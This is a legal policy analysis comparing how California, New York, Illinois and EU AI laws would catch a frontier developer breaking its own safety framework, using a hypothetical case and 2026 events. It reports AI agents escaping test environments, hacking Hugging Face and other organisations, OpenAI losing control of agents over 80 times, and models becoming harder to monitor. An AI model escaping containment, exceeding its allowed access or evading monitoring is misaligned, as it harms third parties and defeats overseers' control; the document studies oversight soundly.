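The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories who follow it can expect a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. They may also face more requests for access to their models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission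 Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance.

A company that refuses to sign also avoids the commitment to hire external evaluators. If the industry paper is right about the Act, Meta can rely on its own staff to test its models, as long as the tests are state of the art. But the Commission may be more likely to send evaluators to a company that hasn't chosen any itself.

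### Why no one certifies general-purpose models

The makers of some high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices containing AI, must hire a notified body and cannot sell their systems without its certificate. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has approved to check products against EU rules. For many other high-risk systems, the maker's own assessment is enough.

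The European Commission's edition of the AI Act places the rules on notified bodies and certificates in the chapter on high-risk systems. It places the duties of general-purpose model providers in a separate chapter, and the AI Office's powers to supervise those providers in a third, on monitoring and market surveillance.

Certification suits a product with a defined purpose and agreed requirements. For example, a notified body can check how often a tool for reading X-rays misses a tumour. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and there is no agreement on how well it must resist requests for help with a biological weapon, for example, to be safe enough. The Code lets each provider set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a certifier would partly be judging the company against its own standard. Like an audit, a certificate could also become outdated quickly.

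Soder and Oueslati argue that the field is not too young for compulsory outside checks. They point out that EU law already requires such checks for syringes and boilers, and that large online platforms must undergo outside scrutiny every year, even though this scrutiny is also a new field. Platforms are the closer comparison, but they do not need a certificate before they can operate, so the comparison supports regular outside assessment better than it supports certification.

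Without a certificate, a provider of a general-purpose model has no document that proves it has complied. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either. The AI Office can therefore investigate a model even if the provider's external evaluators found nothing wrong with it.

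## What would each law do with the same company and the same failure?

A hypothetical company has annual revenue of $10 billion. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using $200 million worth of computing power. In its published safety framework, the company promises that every model it releases will have a filter to block requests for help with breaking into computer networks. In March 2028 it releases the model without the filter. It does not mention this in its public report on the model or tell any authority.

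By that date all the duties have begun, including Illinois's audit. Suppose also that Newsom had signed SB 1047 and the state had kept its original compute threshold. All five laws then cover the company. The model used three times the American compute threshold and thirty times the European one, and it cost twice SB 1047's minimum of $100 million. The company's revenue is twenty times the $500 million that makes a developer "large" in California, New York and Illinois. It has no earlier violations, and at first nobody is hurt.

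### SB 1047 as passed

The attorney general and a hired auditor could both have noticed the missing filter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the company to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of the release, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. To keep quiet about the breach, the company would have had to break the law by missing the deadline or signing a false statement. But nobody would have had a duty to read these statements or follow up on missing ones. The auditor would have been more likely to find the missing filter, perhaps a year after the release.

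Developers also had 72 hours to report a "critical failure" of technical controls if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The company could have argued that a filter it left out on purpose had not failed, so this deadline might not have applied.

The auditor could have read the company's unredacted test records, but could only have recommended adding the filter. The attorney general could have demanded the full safety protocol and audit report, and could have asked a court to order the filter, though the court would probably have wanted evidence of irreparable injury.

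The largest penalties depend on the cost of the computing power:

- first violation: 10% × $200 million = $20 million;
- later violation: 30% × $200 million = $60 million.

These penalties required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Since nobody has been hurt, the result would have depended on how a court read the last phrase. If "imminent" describes both the risk and the threat, the attorney general would have needed evidence that an attack was close, and the maximum penalty might have been zero. If it describes only the risk, any threat to public safety would have been enough, and a capable hacking assistant open to the public might well have qualified.

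### SB 53

Under current California law, no official or auditor is responsible for checking for the filter. An employee, a journalist or an outside tester might notice that it is missing at any time after the release, or never. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the company's report on the model must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework. A careful reader might notice that the summary doesn't mention the filter. The company could reply that it had listed every step it took and that the law does not require it to list the steps it skipped.

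Outsiders can examine only the published documents and the model itself. A tester could ask the model for help with hacking, but a refusal would prove little about the filter, since the company may also have trained the model to refuse. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect internal records and no power to order the company to add the filter.

Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for breaking the framework is $1 million. If a court also found that the model's report did not meet the law's requirements, the total could reach $2 million. A third violation, for misleading readers, could bring it to $3 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations when one decision breaks several duties.

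The company might escape even the first $1 million because of how SB 53 defines a framework. The law defines it as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a cyberattack counts towards that risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A filter against misuse mostly stops human criminals, who may direct the attack themselves. The company could therefore argue that its promise was never legally part of the framework, even though it appeared in the same document.

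The attorney general could answer that the filter would also stop a criminal who gives the model one instruction and leaves it to carry out the attack alone. The penalty clause also covers a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", with no exception for promises that go beyond the legal minimum. The attorney general's reading seems stronger, but a cautious company could publish its promises about human hackers in a document separate from the framework. The company's argument would have been weaker under SB 1047, whose definition of critical harm included a model giving precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

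The company could also claim that it had dropped the filter from its framework just before the release. It would then have had 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. It would need evidence that it made the change before the release, and the defence would fail once the 30 days had passed without publication.

### The amended RAISE Act

In New York, the same outsiders could notice the missing filter, and so could the state's AI oversight office. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not require the company to send the office anything special when it releases a model, and the regular summaries the office receives cover only internal use. The office would probably learn of it when everyone else did, unless it had already used its rulemaking power to demand more information.

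An official who suspected a problem could question the company or alert the attorney general. But as in California, neither the official nor the attorney general could use the act to inspect internal records or order the company to add the filter.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. If the missing filter and the incomplete report were separate violations, the maximum would be $4 million, and a third violation would raise it to $7 million. But "subsequent" might cover only violations that follow an earlier finding against the company. Three violations in the same case would then cost at most $3 million, as in California. The company could also make the same argument about human hackers, because New York copied California's definitions.

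### The EU AI Act

The AI Office would know about the model long before its release. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, which is one-thirtieth of this model's total. If training ran at a steady pace for 90 days, the model would pass the threshold on day 3 and the notice would be due by about day 17. The Office would then have more than two months to ask about safeguards before training ended, though the notice would not reveal the missing filter.

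A company that builds products on the model could also notice the gap and complain, and the EU's scientific panel could send an alert. If the developer had signed the Code of Practice, outside evaluators should normally have tested the model before release.

The Office could demand internal documents and, if necessary, test the model, possibly with access to its weights. If that evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could require the company to add the filter. It could also restrict or withdraw the model, but it would struggle to justify doing so if the filter solved the problem.

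The European Commission could fine this company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover: 3% × $10 billion = $300 million.

The AI Act does not make a company's own framework binding in itself, so the Commission, unlike California's attorney general, would have to show that the company had failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risk. If the model was poor at hacking, or other safeguards worked well, the company's breach of its framework might have violated California law but not the AI Act.

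The company takes in about $1.14 million an hour, so it would take in enough to pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about 53 minutes. It would need less than 18 hours for SB 1047's maximum of $20 million, and 11 days for the EU's maximum of $300 million. The EU would probably fine it much less for a first offence that hurt nobody.

### Illinois's SB 315

In Illinois, the annual audit would probably reveal the missing filter, though perhaps not until a year after the release. The auditor's report must also give the reasons for any material deviation, so the company would have to account for its decision.

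The state might still learn little about the failure. The company may redact the published report to protect cybersecurity or public safety, and it could argue that describing the missing filter would help attackers. The state has no explicit right to the full report, but the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026). The full report would therefore still exist if the attorney general sued.

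Under the act, neither the auditor nor the state can order the company to add the filter. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. As in New York, the meaning of "subsequent" is uncertain.

### If the company lies to the authority

Suppose an official asks whether the filter is running and the company falsely says it is. The false answer matters most in Europe, where it is a separate ground for a fine under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission could fine the company $300 million for the lie alone, even if it could not prove that the missing filter had created a systemic risk.

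The company could argue that the clause covers only answers to formal requests, so that fine might not apply to a lie told during an informal dialogue. Article 101 also does not expressly settle whether fines for the lie and the missing filter would share one 3 percent limit. If each had its own limit, the total could reach $600 million.

SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance with a framework, whether or not the company publishes them, so in California the lie would be a second violation and raise the maximum penalty to $2 million. In New York and Illinois the maximum would be $4 million if the lie counted as a subsequent violation, and $2 million if it did not.

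SB 1047 was weakest on false statements. It banned a false statement about a safety protocol only if the statement also broke another state law. Without harm or an imminent danger, the bill added no clear fine for lying to the attorney general, although other laws might have imposed one.

### If an employee reports it

Now suppose the company tells the truth, but the engineer who built the filter reports, before anyone asks, that nobody switched it on. SB 1047 would have protected the widest group of people, including ordinary employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The attorney general could have checked the engineer's report against the unredacted protocol, and published the report if that served the public interest.

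Of the laws now in force, SB 53 protects the engineer most. It covers employees whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and someone who builds safeguards probably qualifies. If the company dismissed the engineer, the engineer could ask a court for a temporary order. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, and the order would stay in force during an appeal. If the company lost the case, it could also have to pay the engineer's legal fees.

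Illinois's act protects the same group of employees but gives them no right to sue. Wilson Sonsini contrasts this with California, where employees can sue over retaliation themselves. An Illinois engineer would have to rely on the state's separate Whistleblower Act. In New York the engineer would depend on general labour law because the act offers no protection, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

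The AI Office could do the most with the engineer's report. The engineer could send it anonymously, and the Office could then demand the company's records on the filter. In California, the attorney general would receive direct evidence of a breach, but the maximum penalty would still be $1 million.

### If the company uses the model only internally

Suppose instead that the company never releases the model. Its engineers use it to write software, and the company has promised in its framework to apply the same filter to internal models. The EU would have the weakest case, because the AI Act may not cover a model that never goes on the market. The Commission could have a case if the model ran an essential part of a service for customers. If engineers used it only to build the next model, the Commission might have no power to act.

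SB 1047 would have worked best here. Its safety duties would have applied to any use of a model other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The bill would have banned such use if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an auditor would have checked compliance each year even if the company never released the model. It is less clear whether the company would have had to submit a statement of compliance. One clause required a statement within 30 days of this kind of internal use, but another limited the annual statement to models in "commercial or public use". A court would have had to decide whether writing software for the company's own business counted as commercial use.

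Illinois has the best law now in force, because its auditor must also check whether the company follows its framework for internal models. In California and New York, the company would not have to publish a report on the model, since it had not made the model available to outsiders. It would still have to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that had made no assessment could argue that it had nothing to send, though it might then be breaking its own framework.

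New York's act also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If the company built and used the model entirely in California, New York could do nothing about the missing filter.

### If harm follows

In the last variation, the company releases the model and a criminal group uses it to attack hospitals in the United States and Europe. Two patients die, and the attack causes $30 million in damage.

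This change affects SB 1047's penalties more than any other law's. The attorney general would no longer have needed to prove an imminent danger, so the maximum for a first violation would clearly have been $20 million. But the attorney general would still have had to prove that the company's violation caused the harm, and the company would have argued that the criminals caused it.

SB 1047 also allowed claims for damages. If a court had awarded the full $30 million in damages on top of the penalty, the total would have been $50 million, before any punitive damages. But the bill did not specify whose losses the attorney general could recover.

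In California, New York and Illinois, the deaths might make a court more willing to impose the maximum penalty but would not raise that maximum. The company might not have to report the attack as a critical safety incident, because two deaths and $30 million in damage fall far below the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and the model did not escape control or deceive its developer.

Even a larger attack might not have to be reported under these rules. If 60 people died but the criminals directed every step, the company could say that the model had acted under meaningful human oversight. The incident would count if the criminals had instead given the model a target and let it work alone. The company would then have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and failing to do so would be another violation.

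The EU AI Act responds best to the harm itself. The company would have to report a serious incident without undue delay, and the Commission would have a much stronger case for restricting the model until the filter was in place. The maximum fine would still be $300 million, but the deaths would justify a larger fine within that limit.

The table shows the original case first and then each change. The amounts are maximum penalties, and those for the original case cover only the missing filter.

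| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice | Auditor, attorney general, employees | Readers, outside testers, employees | The same people, plus the state office | AI Office, its experts, downstream companies, employees | Auditor, readers, employees |
| When | Statement due after 30 days; audit within about a year | Any time after release, or never | Any time after release, or never | Questions can begin during training | Audit within about a year |
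| Access | Auditor sees unredacted material; attorney general can demand the full protocol and audit report | Public documents and the released model | The same, unless the office's rules require more | Internal documents and the model, possibly its weights | Auditor sees necessary materials; state gets a redacted report |
| Possible orders | Court order | None in the act | None in the act | Reduce the risk, restrict or withdraw the model | None in the act |
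| First violation | $20 million, or nothing without an imminent danger | $1 million | $1 million | $300 million | $1 million |
| Later violation | $60 million, on the same condition | $1 million | $3 million | $300 million | $3 million |
| Company lies | No clear extra fine | $2 million in total | $2 million or $4 million in total | $300 million for the lie alone, perhaps $600 million in total | $2 million or $4 million in total |
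| Employee reports it | Widest protection | Strongest protection now in force | No protection in the act | Office can demand the records | Protection, but no right to sue under the act |
| Internal use only | Audit and ban on unreasonable risk | Summary of any risk assessment | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Possibly no power to act | Audit and summary of any risk assessment |
| Two deaths and $30 million in damage | $20 million, plus damages | Still $1 million; probably no incident report | Still $1 million; probably no incident report | Still $300 million; incident report and stronger case for restrictions | Still $1 million; probably no incident report |
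| What depends on interpretation | Whether the danger must be imminent | Whether a promise about human hackers is part of the framework | The same question, and what "subsequent" means | Whether the missing filter breaches the duty to mitigate; whether internal use counts | The same questions as in New York |

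## Do these laws catch a developer that breaks its own safety rules?

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on model providers since August. By 6 December 2026, no developer was known to have paid a penalty under either law. The New York and Illinois acts had not yet begun to apply. The public record consists mainly of one disputed product release and a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

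| Event | How it came to light | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without safeguards that its framework required | A watchdog group made the allegation | None |
| An agent running on OpenAI models hacks the company Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | California lawsuit; European information requests |
| An Anthropic model breaks into three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it | European information requests |
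| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times during tests | OpenAI told California's attorney general, according to the state | Part of the California lawsuit |

### A disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework

The clearest allegation that a developer broke its own framework came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, which requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

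OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

Under the Midas Project's reading, an outsider has to show that the model reached the high level and that the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, the outsider must also show that the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about that. A few words in a framework can therefore determine whether outsiders can check if a company kept its promise.

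SB 53 also requires a company to publish and explain any material change to its framework. OpenAI had nothing to amend if its safety report only clarified what the framework had always meant. But if the report changed the meaning, the attorney general could argue that the original promise still applied. The audit clause that California deleted from SB 53 would have required auditors to look for this kind of ambiguity.

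The attorney general has not announced any action over the allegation. He may have found OpenAI's reading reasonable or lacked the evidence to challenge it, or he may still be looking into it. The allegation came from readers of public documents, who could not determine whether it was correct.

### A hack that did not have to be reported

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Soares reports that OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

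California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a compulsory incident report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Their conclusion is plausible, because most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), and no accounts of the hack mention any of these.

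The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer, fits the hack only loosely, because an agent can break into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer. The hack would come closer to the definition if the agent also hid its escape from OpenAI's monitoring, but the state would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. Wiener has a good case on this point, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report dangerous failures of technical controls even if nobody was hurt. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks a company fits that description fairly well.

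In August, a month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

Little is publicly known about the incidents that developers did report. According to Goodwin (2025), a report to the Office of Emergency Services must explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. State officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. But the office's anonymised annual summaries do not begin until 2027, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

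Even those summaries will omit any incident that a developer wrongly decided was not reportable, unless a member of the public reported it. The developer judges its own incidents first, and if it doesn't file a report, officials have no document to review.

### California turned to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, after the Hugging Face hack, and then subpoenaed OpenAI for information, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

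*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state's allegations. OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the hack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it removed protections from models during experiments and training, and continued tests despite evidence that its defences were too weak. In the state's view, OpenAI was flouting its own policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

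OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one it had commissioned, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair point about the industry, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

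This is the nearest California has come to punishing a frontier developer for breaking its own safety rules, but the legal grounds Smalley reports are the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bars unlawful as well as unfair business practices, so a breach of SB 53 might support a claim under it. Bonta could also have used SB 53 directly if the policies in question were part of OpenAI's framework, which must cover the risks of using models internally.

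The older laws offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for penalties. Bonta is asking the judge to stop the alleged practices and to order the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them. But the penalty he seeks is $2,500 per violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each one. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted everyone whom OpenAI had misled.

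The dispute over the subpoena also shows how hard it is to investigate a company without a regular right to see its records. Bonta complained that OpenAI had replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the state spent weeks demanding evidence that a compliance auditor under Illinois's law could routinely request. Even so, the state did get the figure of more than 80 incidents by questioning OpenAI, and SB 53 would probably have required the company to report few or none of them.

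### What the AI Office has done since August

The European Union did not discover the Hugging Face hack either. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post. Soares quotes a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, that Europe had responded with "silence".

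The AI Office has a partial excuse, because it could not compel a provider to answer questions until 2 August. But providers' duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year. If Benifei is right, OpenAI either did not tell the Office before the news became public or did not think it had to.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty providers in August, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The post describes one set of requests on the safety of the most advanced models and another on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of the Office's voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. A blog is weak evidence for the exact number, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model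 providers, confirms that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

On 9 October *KI-Angriffe* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Office had asked providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

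The Commission contacted both companies again in November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has not announced any model evaluation under its new powers, any order to change a model, or any fine for a model provider.

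Any formal case would first have to address the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers on the other side argue that the Act doesn't cover laboratory tests at all. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on the European market, because their providers would then clearly have safety duties for them.

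The Office has mostly dealt with models' cyber abilities through cooperation. In June, for example, Anthropic agreed to give it access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* describes the Commission's response to such models as working with member states, AI providers, industry and international partners. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test and evaluate models, which suggests that it expects to do more than read documents.

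In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Almost everything publicly known about the incidents of summer 2026 began with a company's own account, which supports their argument.

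California sued four months after the hack, while the Commission was still reading replies. That does not make California's system stronger, because Bonta relied on general powers that he would have had without SB 53. He also sued partly because he thought OpenAI had withheld information. The Commission has less need to go to court for information, because it can fine a provider that gives an incomplete answer to a formal request.

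The Commission has also used a broader law, the Digital Services Act, against an AI product. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X under that law after manipulated sexual images made with the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Unlike most safeguard failures inside a laboratory, the images were visible to anyone who used the platform.

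### What a score of published documents can show

Researchers can also compare many developers at once by grading what they publish. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which California's expert group cited, did this before SB 53 existed. A similar study of SB 53 might give a framework one point for each of the law's ten required subjects that it covers. A score of eight would indicate two possible violations. Repeating the study each year would show whether companies' promises were becoming vaguer.

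Such a study measures what a company has written. OpenAI's framework would get credit for describing safeguards against dangerous cyber abilities whether or not OpenAI applied them to GPT-5.3-Codex. A scorer might deduct marks for ambiguous wording, but would still need internal records to learn what happened before the release. As a result, a company could neglect the procedures it describes at length and still outscore one that follows a short list.

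The same limit applies in Europe. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice send their most detailed safety document, the Model Report, to the AI Office. An outside scorer may see only part of it, so a company could score low because the information is confidential rather than because it complies poorly.

### How much can so few cases show?

The few known breaches could reflect very different amounts of rule-breaking. Two known cases would suggest about four breaches in total if outsiders notice half of them, but about a hundred if they notice one in fifty. Nobody knows the detection rate, because undetected breaches can't be counted.

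The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. A skipped test may harm nobody outside the company, whereas a hack has an outside victim who may notice it and complain. Companies that publish detailed frameworks and admit their incidents also give critics more information than secretive competitors do, so OpenAI and Anthropic may appear in this record partly because they told the public more.

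Publication of a safety framework, which transparency mandates require, let a small watchdog group challenge one of the world's largest AI developers, and the developer admitted that part of the framework was ambiguous. There is no evidence yet that SB 53's penalties change what companies do. The law may have made some companies more careful in private, but no one can tell from the absence of cases whether it has.

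Direct supervision has a shorter record. The AI Office has shown that it can ask a company for documents, reject them as insufficient and ask again. It has not yet used its power to access a model's code or order a fix against an unwilling provider. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and by December four of those months had passed without a formal case against a model provider.

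Compulsory audits have no track record yet. The independent report that OpenAI commissioned after the Hugging Face hack shows that a developer can arrange an outside review when it wants one. But OpenAI ordered that report after a public failure, whereas an annual auditor would have to look for failures that nobody had noticed. Illinois's first audits, in 2028, should make it possible to compare what auditors and the public find, because the auditors will check large developers against published frameworks that watchdogs and journalists can also read. If the auditors find many breaches that the public missed, and the companies do not redact them, the results will give the first rough measure of how many breaches go undetected under a transparency mandate.

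## Why did Europe give its regulator more power than the American states gave theirs?

The European Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer to a formal request, but neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's lets officials do this. Four things might explain the difference: the Commission was already a powerful regulator, the states may have wanted to save money, AI companies lobbied against strong oversight, and the federal government threatened to override state laws.

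### The weaker system that Europe considered

In November 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build products on, should largely regulate themselves. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first.

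Their joint paper called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have written "model cards" describing what their models could do and where they fell short. A governance body could have helped draft guidelines and check how developers used the cards. If developers broke the codes, penalties could have followed later.

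The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, and that the law should therefore regulate applications instead of the technology. California's trade groups made the same argument against SB 1047, and Newsom's veto message made a similar one. France and Germany also had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and critics attributed the proposal partly to pressure from these companies.

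The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 resembled the rejected proposal in some ways. Providers can follow a code of practice, they must document their models, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until a year after they began. But the final Act backed the code with legal duties, set the date for penalties in advance, and gave a central office the power to test models and require changes. Even the rejected proposal allowed for a public body to check developers' documents, which SB 53 does not require any official to do.

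The EU's voting rules may help explain why the three governments did not get their way. At least four governments must object to block a law in the Council, where the member states vote, and the Act also needed the Parliament's agreement. In California, Newsom could veto SB 1047 on his own, and in New York, Hochul could demand changes in return for her signature.

### Did the Commission's existing powers make the difference?

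The Commission already investigated and fined companies under competition law and the Digital Services Act. The Act's main duties had taken effect only three months before the joint paper, so negotiators had a recent example of central supervision. The EU's data protection law was a warning against relying on national authorities.

Like these older laws, the AI Act provides for binding commitments and fines based on turnover. Christoph notes that its 3 percent maximum for model providers is lower than the 6 percent under the Digital Services Act and the 4 percent under data protection law. For a legislature that had already allowed those fines, allowing smaller ones for AI was not a large change.

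This evidence is circumstantial, because similar procedures do not prove why negotiators chose them. The Commission also helped shape a law that it would enforce, because it proposes EU legislation and takes part in the negotiations. No agency in California or New York had a comparable role.

New York offers a partial test within the United States. Its Department of Financial Services had regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended RAISE Act placed the new AI office in that department and let the office write rules. New York thus had a more suitable regulator than California did, and it created the stronger office.

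But the same amendment removed the state's right to see a developer's full safety protocol. New York already had a regulator, which may explain why the state put the office there and why the office can make rules, but not why it cannot inspect a developer. California also had an agency that might have overseen AI. Its privacy agency was drafting rules on automated decision-making in March 2024, according to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047. Wiener proposed a new division in the Department of Technology instead.

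### Would a state regulator have cost too much?

In a letter of 8 May 2024, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other trade groups opposed to SB 1047 warned that the bill would cost California tens of millions of dollars in a difficult budget year (SIIA, 2024).

The official estimates were lower. In May the Senate Appropriations Committee reported start-up costs of more than $7 million and running costs of more than $9 million a year, including the cost of 24 permanent posts. These figures covered the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the Division and its supervisory board at $5 million to $10 million a year. The state's main budget, the General Fund, faced a structural deficit of tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. The Department of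 Technology warned that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times as much as the state did.

The timing of the amendments gives the cost explanation some support. On 16 May the Senate's appropriations committee adopted amendments that deleted several of the Division's responsibilities. The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill on 15 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024), the same day that Wiener's amendments abolished the Division. His ally Calvin cited complaints about institutional overhead. But "overhead" can mean bureaucracy as well as expense, and Anthropic had sent its request to abolish the Division to the chair of that Assembly committee. The dates therefore cannot show whether the Division was abolished because of cost or lobbying.

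The Division could also have charged developers fees to cover its costs. If five developers had shared $10 million a year, each would have paid $2 million, or 2% of the minimum computing cost of a covered model.

The treatment of CalCompute is further evidence that cost was not the main reason. The Department of Technology expected CalCompute to need about $7.5 million in its first year and $7.4 million a year after that, roughly as much as the Division. Wiener kept CalCompute in the bill but made it depend on later funding. He could have done the same with the Division if money had been the only problem.

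Cost is an even weaker explanation for the deletion of SB 53's audit. The Department of Justice's estimate of about $2 million a year dates from August 2025, when the audit was still in the bill, and the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) gave no separate figure for the audit. Developers would have paid the auditors, and the state would mainly have handled short summaries of the auditors' reports. Planning for CalCompute, which stayed in the bill, was estimated to cost $2.5 million. Deleting the audit therefore saved the state little, though it spared developers a recurring expense.

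A regulator with more ambitious duties would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated in January that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would need tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally have covered. New York has since required large developers to pay for its AI office, which shows that a state can charge the industry for oversight.

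EU legislators created the AI Office's strong powers first and left most of the funding to later budgets, so spare money does not explain why they granted those powers. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, far more than California had planned for, but a shortage of money may still limit how often it uses its powers.

### What companies asked for and what they got

In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce complained of the Division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview", according to CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee* (2024). The ten trade groups repeated the complaint in May. They also feared that the Division's tests would conflict with federal standards, and thought it safer for developers to keep sensitive documents than to send them to the state.

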